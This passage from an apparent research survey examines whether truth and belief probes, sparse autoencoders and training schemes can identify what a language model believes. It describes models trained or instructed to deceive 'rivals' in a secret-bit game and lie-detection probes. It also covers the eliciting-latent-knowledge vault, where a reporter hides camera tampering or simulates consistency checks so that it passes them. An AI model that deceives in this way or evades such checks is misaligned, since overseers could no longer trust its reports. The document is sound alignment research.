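Salience may still be informative in practice. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often find meaningful parallel lines when they plot activations along the directions of greatest variance, although models that make the same predictions need not all have such lines. They suggest that the model's width, its architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of these equivalent models over others. If training also tended to make beliefs salient, a method could use that, but only experiments on training could show whether it does.

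### Recovering the concepts behind a text

The theorems about predictors relate one model's activations to another's, without interpreting either. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, go further by assuming a process that generates the text. An author's text depends on a set of hidden concepts c, such as its topic and sentiment. Each concept has a limited number of possible values, and the concepts may influence one another in any way. They generate both the context x and the next token y, which are otherwise independent:

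p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. If a network predicts the next token perfectly, then under certain conditions its last-layer activations are approximately

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b,

where c₁, …, c_ℓ are the possible combinations, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The activations are therefore a linear function of the log-probabilities that a perfect reader would give to the concepts after reading x.

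The approximation requires the diversity condition, and it improves as the context and next token come closer to determining the concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts, such as a speaker's intent, may never show in the text. The tokens used for the diversity condition must have linearly independent vectors but nearly the same implications for the concepts. Liu and colleagues consider this plausible because a single token usually depends on only a few concepts.

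The matrix A doesn't have to be invertible, and for a realistic number of concepts it can't be. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but the last layer has only a few thousand coordinates. Many different lists of log-probabilities therefore produce the same activations, so the theorem doesn't imply that we can recover the whole list. According to a corollary, a linear classifier can read off a single concept when the text nearly determines all of them.

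Liu and colleagues tested this first on simulated data. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables rose, as the theorem predicts. They then took 27 yes-or-no concepts from a test of word analogies, using examples that differed in only one concept. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the examples' activations and trained a linear classifier. In models including Llama and Pythia, each classifier's weights lined up with the difference for its own concept much more than with the others.

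This result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. A classifier trained to separate two groups usually points roughly from one to the other, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. We would therefore expect much the same pattern under many other accounts of what the activations represent.

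### Is belief one of these concepts?

An author's belief could be one of the concepts, because someone who thinks the river froze last night writes different sentences from someone who thinks it didn't. But a network did not write most of the text it learned from, so when it infers an author's belief from that text, it represents what someone else thinks.

The network's own belief would enter the theory differently. Let w be the fact itself, such as whether the river froze. If w is one of the concepts, then p(w | x) is the probability that a reader of x assigns to that fact, which is what we mean by a credence. On this view, a belief is the reader's probability for a variable that generates the text, rather than one of those variables. Liu and colleagues' theorem seems well suited to finding it, since the activations depend on probabilities of this kind.

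But the text may not determine p(w | x). Suppose a fact affects what people write only through what they believe about it, and call the author's belief a. The distribution of the text is then

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | a) p(y | a) p(a),

which doesn't contain w at all. For example, when an author thinks that a herbal remedy works, the remedy might in fact work 90% of the time, or only 10% of the time. If authors write the same things in both cases, a perfect predictor of their text doesn't need to know which is right. After reading an enthusiastic article, one reader could have a credence of 0.9 that the remedy works and another a credence of 0.1, with identical predictions for the next word.

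Many facts leave more traces than this. If a river froze, there may be temperature records, reports of closed bridges and entries in several diaries, and the freeze can explain why they agree. A network that represents this fact could predict the next report better than one that treats each author's opinion separately. But a widespread misconception also makes authors agree, and representing it may improve predictions just as much. The theorem doesn't establish how often prediction requires a network to represent facts separately from common opinion, which is an empirical question.

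After a model learns to predict text, developers use ratings and rewards to turn it into an assistant, so its predictions no longer match the distribution of the original text. Roeder and colleagues' theorem still applies, because it concerns only the formula for the predictions. Applying Liu and colleagues' theorem would require a new account of the process that generates the assistant's text.

### Sparse dictionaries

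Sparsity is an assumption about the activations themselves. Sparse dictionary learning assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with at most K of the weights z different from zero.

The list can contain many more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn both the directions, which are its features, and the weights.

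If we already knew the directions, the weights in a sparse description would be unique as long as any 2K directions were linearly independent. Suppose a vector h had two sparse descriptions, each using at most K directions. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. Because these directions are linearly independent, all the weights in this combination must be zero, so the two descriptions are the same.

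We can often work out the directions too. If K = 1, every data point lies on a line through the origin, and these lines are the directions. If K = 2, the points lie in planes that each contain two of the directions. When any four directions are linearly independent, two of these planes meet in a line only if they share a direction, and that line is the shared direction. With enough data from every pair of directions, we can therefore recover the whole dictionary from the lines where planes meet, up to the order, sign and length of the directions. But if two features occur only with each other, we can recover only the plane containing their directions, because other pairs of directions in that plane fit the data equally well.

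Beliefs may fit the sparsity assumption badly. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should be inactive in most texts, but the model's belief and the user's belief might both be active for every statement. Suppose each belief is +1 or −1 along its own direction, and that these directions, d₁ and d₂, are perpendicular and have length 1. Describing an activation with d₁ and d₂ then takes two active features, whose absolute weights add up to 2. Describing it with (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 takes only one, the first when the beliefs agree and the second when they disagree. Its absolute weight is √2, about 1.41, in both cases.

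A method that rewards sparsity will therefore return a feature for agreement and a feature for disagreement instead of the two beliefs, whether it counts active features or adds up their weights. More data will not change this. A linear probe could still recover the model's belief by combining these features, but neither feature alone would be the belief.

Real activations are at best approximately sparse, and training an autoencoder may not find the best solution. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of one layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds, which set the random starting weights. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of autoencoder. TopK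 autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, varied more than those trained with a penalty on total feature activation, even at the same sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. The other 70% could still be meaningful, because if a model has many more real features than the autoencoder has room for, each run may find a different selection of them. Finding a feature with every seed wouldn't prove that it is real, since every run could find the agreement feature in the example above. Before relying on a supposed belief feature, a researcher should at least check that it appears again with a new seed.

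### Known concepts as a test

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences for their experiment on voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The grammar let them control how strongly two properties were correlated. For each property, they found the feature that correlated with it most, then averaged these correlations.

Labelled probes and one type of autoencoder kept stable scores until the correlation between two properties in the training data passed 0.5. An autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of sentences (an SSAE) stayed stable even when the two properties were perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues had expected it to do well because sparse representations of changes between concepts are provably identifiable, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee.

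They also tested whether a feature that tracks one property could be used to change only that property. For each property, they set the best feature to five times its highest value in the training data and used a probe on the last layer to measure what changed. Selectivity is the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on the other properties. Independence is a similar ratio comparing how much a property responds to its own feature with how much it responds to the features for other properties. The table shows average scores for a correlation of 0.1 in the training data.

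| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. Since each feature could affect seven to nine values of other properties, the average unintended effect would be about half as large as the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, and the best TopK feature in Pythia scored 1.01.

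When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. Testing for such interference or measuring the features' correlations with the properties would not have revealed the side effects.

The properties in this experiment were simpler than beliefs. The researchers chose them when they wrote the sentences, so they could train the SSAE on pairs that differed in tense or sentiment. Doing the same for beliefs would need pairs of inputs between which the model's belief changes, including some where the truth and the user's opinion stay the same. Researchers can easily change what a prompt claims, but they have no independent way to confirm that the model's belief has changed with it.

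## What do truth labels settle, and what do they leave open?

A single label can rule out a readout that classifies "Paris is in Italy" as true, which no consistency condition can do. Labels also determine which sign of a readout means "true" and rule out arbitrary features such as "Banana". But a label rules out only the readouts that disagree with it, and it records whether a statement is true, which may differ from what the model believes.

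### Which readouts survive the labels?

Suppose one readout always matches the truth, and a rival matches the truth on 95% of statements. The rival has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of matching 20 randomly chosen labels, but only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of matching 100. A modest number of labels will therefore rule out any rival that sometimes differs from the truth on the kind of statement the researcher labels, but no number of labels will rule out one that differs only on other kinds.

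Such rivals are common because of how researchers have to choose their statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the model must be in a position to know each statement and that people must be able to label it unambiguously. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. The true statements that remain are usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these properties would do well on the test data.

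Truth labels also mark a readout of the model's own belief as wrong wherever the model is mistaken. If the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 labelled statements, the researcher could remove those 50, but belief and truth would then agree on all the others, and the researcher could not use the labels to distinguish belief from truth. The researcher would probably have to find the 50 by asking the model, and removing them would leave only statements where the model's answer also matches the truth.

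The mismatch between truth and what a model knows can be much larger than 5%. In the independent preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model completed only 32% of 200 prompts correctly, which is a lower bound on what it knows because recognising a fact is easier than producing it. A linear probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts. The model may have no belief about some of the obscure facts that the labels mark as true.

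Labels also affect the scale of a probe's output. If a model is 90% confident in a group of statements and 70% of them are true, a well-fitted probe should learn to output about 0.7 for that group. It would then predict truth well but understate the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise warn against treating a probe's probabilities as the model's credences.

### Equally accurate probes

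Two probes can both be perfectly accurate and still measure different things. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example with a target T and a nuisance feature N, each either 0 or 1. One score is T, and the other is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. If T is the truth of a statement and N is whether the user agrees with it, then for α = 0.6 the scores are:

| True (T) | User agrees (N) | T | T + 0.6N |
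|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every true statement above every false one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if the user changes their mind about a true statement, the first score stays at 1 while the second changes by 0.6. AUROC doesn't measure how much a score depends on the user's opinion, even when the data include every combination of truth and opinion, as they do here.

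Klein tested how much this matters in practice with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of features. In one pair, the target was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In another, the target was whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In the other two, the target was negative sentiment in product reviews, and the nuisance was negation in one and the use of the first person in the other. For each pair, Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes to data where the target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time, using several methods at seven depths in the network.

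Klein measured sensitivity using edits that changed only the nuisance, such as rewriting a reviewer's remarks about the food. Sensitivity is the average change in the score divided by the gap between the two target classes. It is 0 for a probe that ignores the nuisance and 0.6 for the second score in the example. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 for food, from 0.09 to 0.42 for gender and from 0.11 to 0.22 for the first person, and was at most 0.12 for negation. Accuracy predicted sensitivity poorly, with rank correlations from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

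The training data caused most of this dependence. People use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet probes still came to depend on it when Klein's training sample paired it with negative sentiment. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average shift mostly disappeared, although some dependence on food remained. A truth probe fitted to ordinary conversations, in which users are usually right, is likely to depend partly on the user's opinion.

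Klein proposes two diagnostics that require labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The first measures how well the score predicts the nuisance when the target is held fixed. The second measures accuracy only on examples where the target and nuisance differ. The first diagnostic would detect the problem in the table, because among true statements, the table's second score separates those the user accepts from those the user rejects. The second diagnostic would miss it, because a true statement the user rejects still scores higher (1.0) than a false statement the user accepts (0.6).

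In the experiments, however, choosing probes by the second diagnostic was more reliable. Klein also tried this selection method after adding probes with the nuisance direction removed. The table shows the average sensitivity of the selected Qwen probe.

| Target and nuisance | Chosen for accuracy | Chosen on conflicting examples | Same, with nuisance-removed probes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
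| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. The exact sensitivities are less certain, because Klein used two language models to check the edits, and two other models classified 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the meaning or broken the text.

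These diagnostics could test whether a truth probe depends on the user's opinion or the model's answer, because a researcher can label both. They can't test for a nuisance variable that nobody has thought of. They also can't show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's belief, because that would require labels for the belief.

### Truth directions and negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as some of the first truth probes for language models. Their data were labelled statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth to check that the probe had not just learned facts about one subject.

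Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA 30B, with similar success, and then added "not" to some of the statements. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. The extra training data included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject, but accuracy was still poor.

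A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right. With 82% accuracy on the original scientific facts, it would score about 18% on the negated ones. The actual accuracy was between 18% and chance, so the probes probably responded partly to whether the original statement was true and partly to something else.

Marks and Tegmark used simpler, linear probes and found truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. One of their probes just takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this probe did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but about as well on the two larger versions.

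Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure on negation in 2024 by showing that two directions are involved. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A simplified version of their account is

activation = m + t·g + t·n·q,

where m is an average, g is the general truth direction and q is a direction that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is negated. The product t·n is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the "not". "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" is false and negated, so it has t·n = +1.

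For affirmative statements, t and t·n are identical, so a probe fitted only to them learns the combined direction g + q. On negated statements, the truth-dependent part of the activation is t(g − q), and the probe's score for it is

t(g + q)·(g − q) = t(|g|² − |q|²).

If q is longer than g, the probe ranks negated statements in reverse, as Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which uses both kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on negated ones.

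Vicidomini also searched for the direction along which paired true and false statements differ most, without using truth or polarity labels. When the data included both affirmative and negated pairs, the result closely matched the polarity direction (cosine similarity 0.959) and bore little resemblance to the general truth direction (0.157). In this case, truth labels on both kinds of statement provided information that the size of the difference did not.

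### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative importance of the two directions changes across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and the general direction was stronger in later layers.

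Probes fitted to affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers. The training labels were the same at every layer, so the improvement must come from how the network arranges its activations. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements at layer 4 would have missed the problem.

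Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the statements. Truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts. A probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to facts about cities but poorly to sums with two or three operations. Transfer was also poor for counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. Another linear probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed.

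Changing the prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers added "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those without the question, and probes trained without it often did worse at some layers. The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Perpendicular directions may still sort statements in much the same way, as with Roger's CCS probes, but because accuracy dropped, a probe validated with one prompt needs to be retested with another.

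These results show that labels for one type of statement, at one layer and with one prompt, don't determine how a probe will classify other statements. The researchers tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read activations only at the last token, so a more general representation of truth may still exist in other models or other parts of the network.

### Random labels and wording

A high score may also come mostly from the probe or the text rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test for the first possibility by comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. But they can't distinguish T from T + 0.6N, because the probes for both are equally simple.

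Vicidomini instead used shuffled labels to check whether choosing the best of 29 layers had inflated the results. In each of 200 trials, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, above the 0.5 expected without choosing the best layer. The real labels gave 0.938 on well-known facts, higher than in any shuffled trial.

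Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much of a probe's success the wording alone could explain. The method trains a classifier on simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters and words, and treats its score as a floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input would allow. The probe's result is then

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's datasets, with the ceiling set to 1. The floor was near chance for most datasets but reached 0.97–0.99 for statements about which of two numbers is larger. One can often guess from the wording whether these statements are true. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. We therefore learn little about the model from a high probe score on these statements.

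Transfer between datasets provided better evidence. After training on the number statements, the published probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier, which sets the floor, scored 0.49. The probes therefore achieved about 94% of the possible improvement over the floor ((0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49)). After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the probes scored 0.96–0.99 on negated translations, against a floor of 0.50.

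The method gave weaker support for probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These probes had accuracies of 0.94–0.98, but a classifier given only the conversation text reached 0.92–0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them. A probe for the user's beliefs could have the same problem if users state their opinions.

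A low floor rules out only the text features that the researcher included. Wording does not easily explain Marks and Tegmark's transfer results, but a probe that tracks what most people believe, or the answer the model would give, could produce them just as well.

### Perfect aliasing

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe trained only on ally trials can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish t from t·n. In the main version of the game, the user assigns new letters to the values 0 and 1 on each trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model will output.

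Jayabahu proves that the probe's two possible scores on rival trials must add up to 1. Fitting a probe to either set of labels on ally trials gives the same probe. On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so switching from one set to the other exchanges the positive and negative cases that AUROC compares. Therefore,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1.

The probe that scored 0.006 for truth on the rewarded Gemma-2-9B model would therefore score 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The table shows the AUROC for truth on rival trials for probes like this one, fitted only to ally trials, and for probes fitted to both ally and rival trials.

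| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted to allies only | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, smaller training steps | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ally-only probes mostly tracked the truth. The identity therefore doesn't determine whether a probe will follow the truth or the prescribed answer. The low scores might also reflect the answer the model actually gives, which in the first two rows is always the prescribed one. Jayabahu did not report the comparison that could separate these possibilities.

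In the models with low final scores, the ally-only probe still tracked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Negation showed the opposite pattern, with misleading early layers, so it isn't safe to rely on either early or late layers as a general rule.

The bit was readable by layer 4, which is consistent with the second probe reading a copy of it from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading a computed result. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result. A direction fitted to stated bits also transferred poorly to inferred bits. Its AUROC fell to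 0.282 in a rewarded Gemma model, although a newly fitted probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu didn't compare the two kinds of probe using the same number of examples.

Refitting a probe can make a model appear to have changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions to deceive rivals, fitted a probe using one of them, and tested the frozen probe on the other 14, where its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When Jayabahu refitted the probe on the ally trials for each instruction, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On the trials where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth.

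Probes meant to detect lying can have the same ambiguity. Researchers often train them to distinguish activations under honest instructions from activations under deceptive ones. Suppose the two kinds of instruction are equally common, and the model lies 0% of the time under the first and 90% under the second. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree in 95% of cases. If the model always obeys, they agree completely, and the probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Determining which it detects requires cases where the model disobeys.

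### Does a truth probe read the probability of an answer?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a question, and many continuations can give the same answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the set of continuations that give an answer the answer's basin, and the total probability of that set the answer's mass. For example, the mass of "Canberra" includes the probabilities of "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". They propose that probes for correctness, safety and social bias mainly detect this mass.

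More precisely, they hypothesize a single direction w, shared across questions. Whenever answer a has more mass than answer b, the average activation after a should lie further along w than the average after b. A second direction, read before the model answers, should track how concentrated the probabilities are. They measure concentration by adding the squares of the masses, which gives 0.54 for answers with masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.34 for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Given pairs of new questions, linear probes correctly identify which has the more concentrated probabilities 63–78% of the time.

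To separate probability mass from correctness, Yu and colleagues trained probes on two sets of answer pairs. The model gave much more mass to the correct answer in the aligned set and to the wrong answer in the conflict set. The label "correct" meant the same thing in both sets. They tested both probes on the same new questions, using four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models and three datasets about science, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations, the aligned probe chose the correct answer more often than a baseline based on the answers' mean log-probability, and the conflict probe chose it less often than the baseline.

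The conflict probe's training labels were still correct, so it could have used a truth feature independent of mass if the activations contained an equally prominent one. The results suggest that mass was easier to use, at least on these selected pairs.

In another experiment, the researchers trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify the one with more mass. The table shows how often these probes chose the correct answer to new science questions. It also shows the results for probes trained on pairs with large differences in mass, where an answer could be right or wrong.

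| Model | Mean log-probability | Large differences in mass | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

A probe can therefore learn to choose correct answers without seeing one in training. The margin over the baseline is harder to interpret because the masses came from the probabilities of option letters, averaged over different orders of the options, while the baseline used the log-probabilities of the answers. Beating the baseline doesn't show that the probe contained more information about correctness than the option-letter probabilities did.

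These experiments count against the claim that such probes detect correctness itself, but the probes may still detect belief. Suppose a model is 70% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, 25% that it is Sydney and 5% that it is Perth. A readout of these credences would rank Sydney above Perth, so someone could find that readout using only wrong answers. The conflict experiment would also reverse the readout, because its "correct" labels mark the answers the model finds less likely. A probe trained on those labels would learn to prefer answers the model disbelieves, and would then do badly on questions where the model is usually right.

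When a model answers a neutral question frankly, the probability of an answer may therefore be a reasonable measure of its belief. But the most probable answer may be one the model doesn't believe when it is flattering a user, playing a character or deceiving a rival. Yu and colleagues did not test such cases, so we can't tell from their results whether the probes track what the model believes or what it is likely to answer.

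The rewarded Gemma model in Jayabahu's game always answers falsely, and a probe could still recover the true bit, though perhaps only from a copy of the prompt. A stronger test would use facts the model learned in training, with some prompts that lead it to answer truthfully and others that lead it to answer falsely. Truth labels on both kinds of prompt would rule out a probe that only reads the model's answer, but not one that reads what a well-informed person believes. The labels would also be unavailable for questions that nobody can answer.

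## Can training on checkable questions fix the answers to uncheckable ones?

A developer can train a model on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that it will also answer correctly when nobody can check. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is largely about whether that hope is justified. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary vault.

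### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so it contains information that the footage doesn't show.

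The developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on scenes that people can follow completely. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's state into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

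| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | "in the room" | "in the room" |
| A robber takes it in full view | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A robber tampers clumsily and takes it | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A robber fakes the footage perfectly and takes it | no | "gone" | "in the room" |

Christiano and colleagues make this more precise by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and converts them into the person's terms. The human simulator calculates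 what the person would infer from the predicted footage and the actions alone.

Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training questions, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 9,900. If there are no mistakes, both match every label, and the training data give no reason to expect one over the other.

### Better labels

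One remedy is to collect labels for scenes that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and an observer checks only three others. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the scene wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws will match the label. The second reporter will still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

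AI assistants could teach people that physics. However, training a network to predict footage may uncover useful regularities with much less effort than any process that gets people to understand them, so the network could keep using regularities that people don't understand. A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. That model might have no variable corresponding to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to label answers to the question they care about.

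### Penalties on how the reporter computes

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, a developer could try to favour the translator by penalising some feature of the simulator's computation. Christiano and colleagues considered five such penalties. They looked for a conceivable network on which each penalty would fail, because they wanted a method that works however the network reasons.

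A penalty on complexity may favor the translator over the simulator only when the predictor is small enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size. The translator needs only definitions for the concepts in the question, but these may get longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" may require very long definitions. For a large enough predictor, the simulator would be simpler.

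Penalising computation time relies on a different advantage of the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. But with 10¹³ variables to search, looking up the answer could take longer than simulating the person. The translator would regain its advantage if the training questions required difficult inferences that the predictor had already made. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a set of questions exists, and they found this approach more hopeful than the earlier ones.

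The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage is probably simulating a viewer. Training could therefore penalise reporters for using variables that come late in the computation. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator cannot answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen rips. This penalty fails with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would often finish before the translator, and it would miss the theft.

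A translator also depends on the details of one particular predictor. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in another predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. The description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, such as one that simulates many atoms obeying a few laws.

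The fifth penalty is for inconsistent answers across scenes. If two nearly identical scenes both involve tampering but people can see it in only one, a simulator will report it only in that one, which looks suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that also simulates the consistency checks and chooses answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues admitted that their argument here was far from conclusive, since some check might make this deception require more computation than translation.

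Each counterexample describes a network on which a penalty could fail, but is not evidence that it would fail on a real one. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, then held a competition for new ideas. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of them, and published counterexamples to several further approaches.

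### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with three types of node: chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for its reward. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when choosing. A policy gives the probability of each choice for each possible observation.

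When the environment changes, for example from ordinary code to code written to deceive a reviewer, some of the probabilities in the diagram change. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every such change. An agent is robustly capable if the policy it assigns to each change earns the highest possible expected reward.

In one of their examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct. Let Y be the truth about a piece of code, D the agent's answer, and E the verdict of a human engineer. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. When the engineer can't tell whether the code is correct, the reward can't depend directly on Y.

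Truthfulness means giving the true value of Y, while honesty means giving the agent's own best guess. An answer D = y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations),

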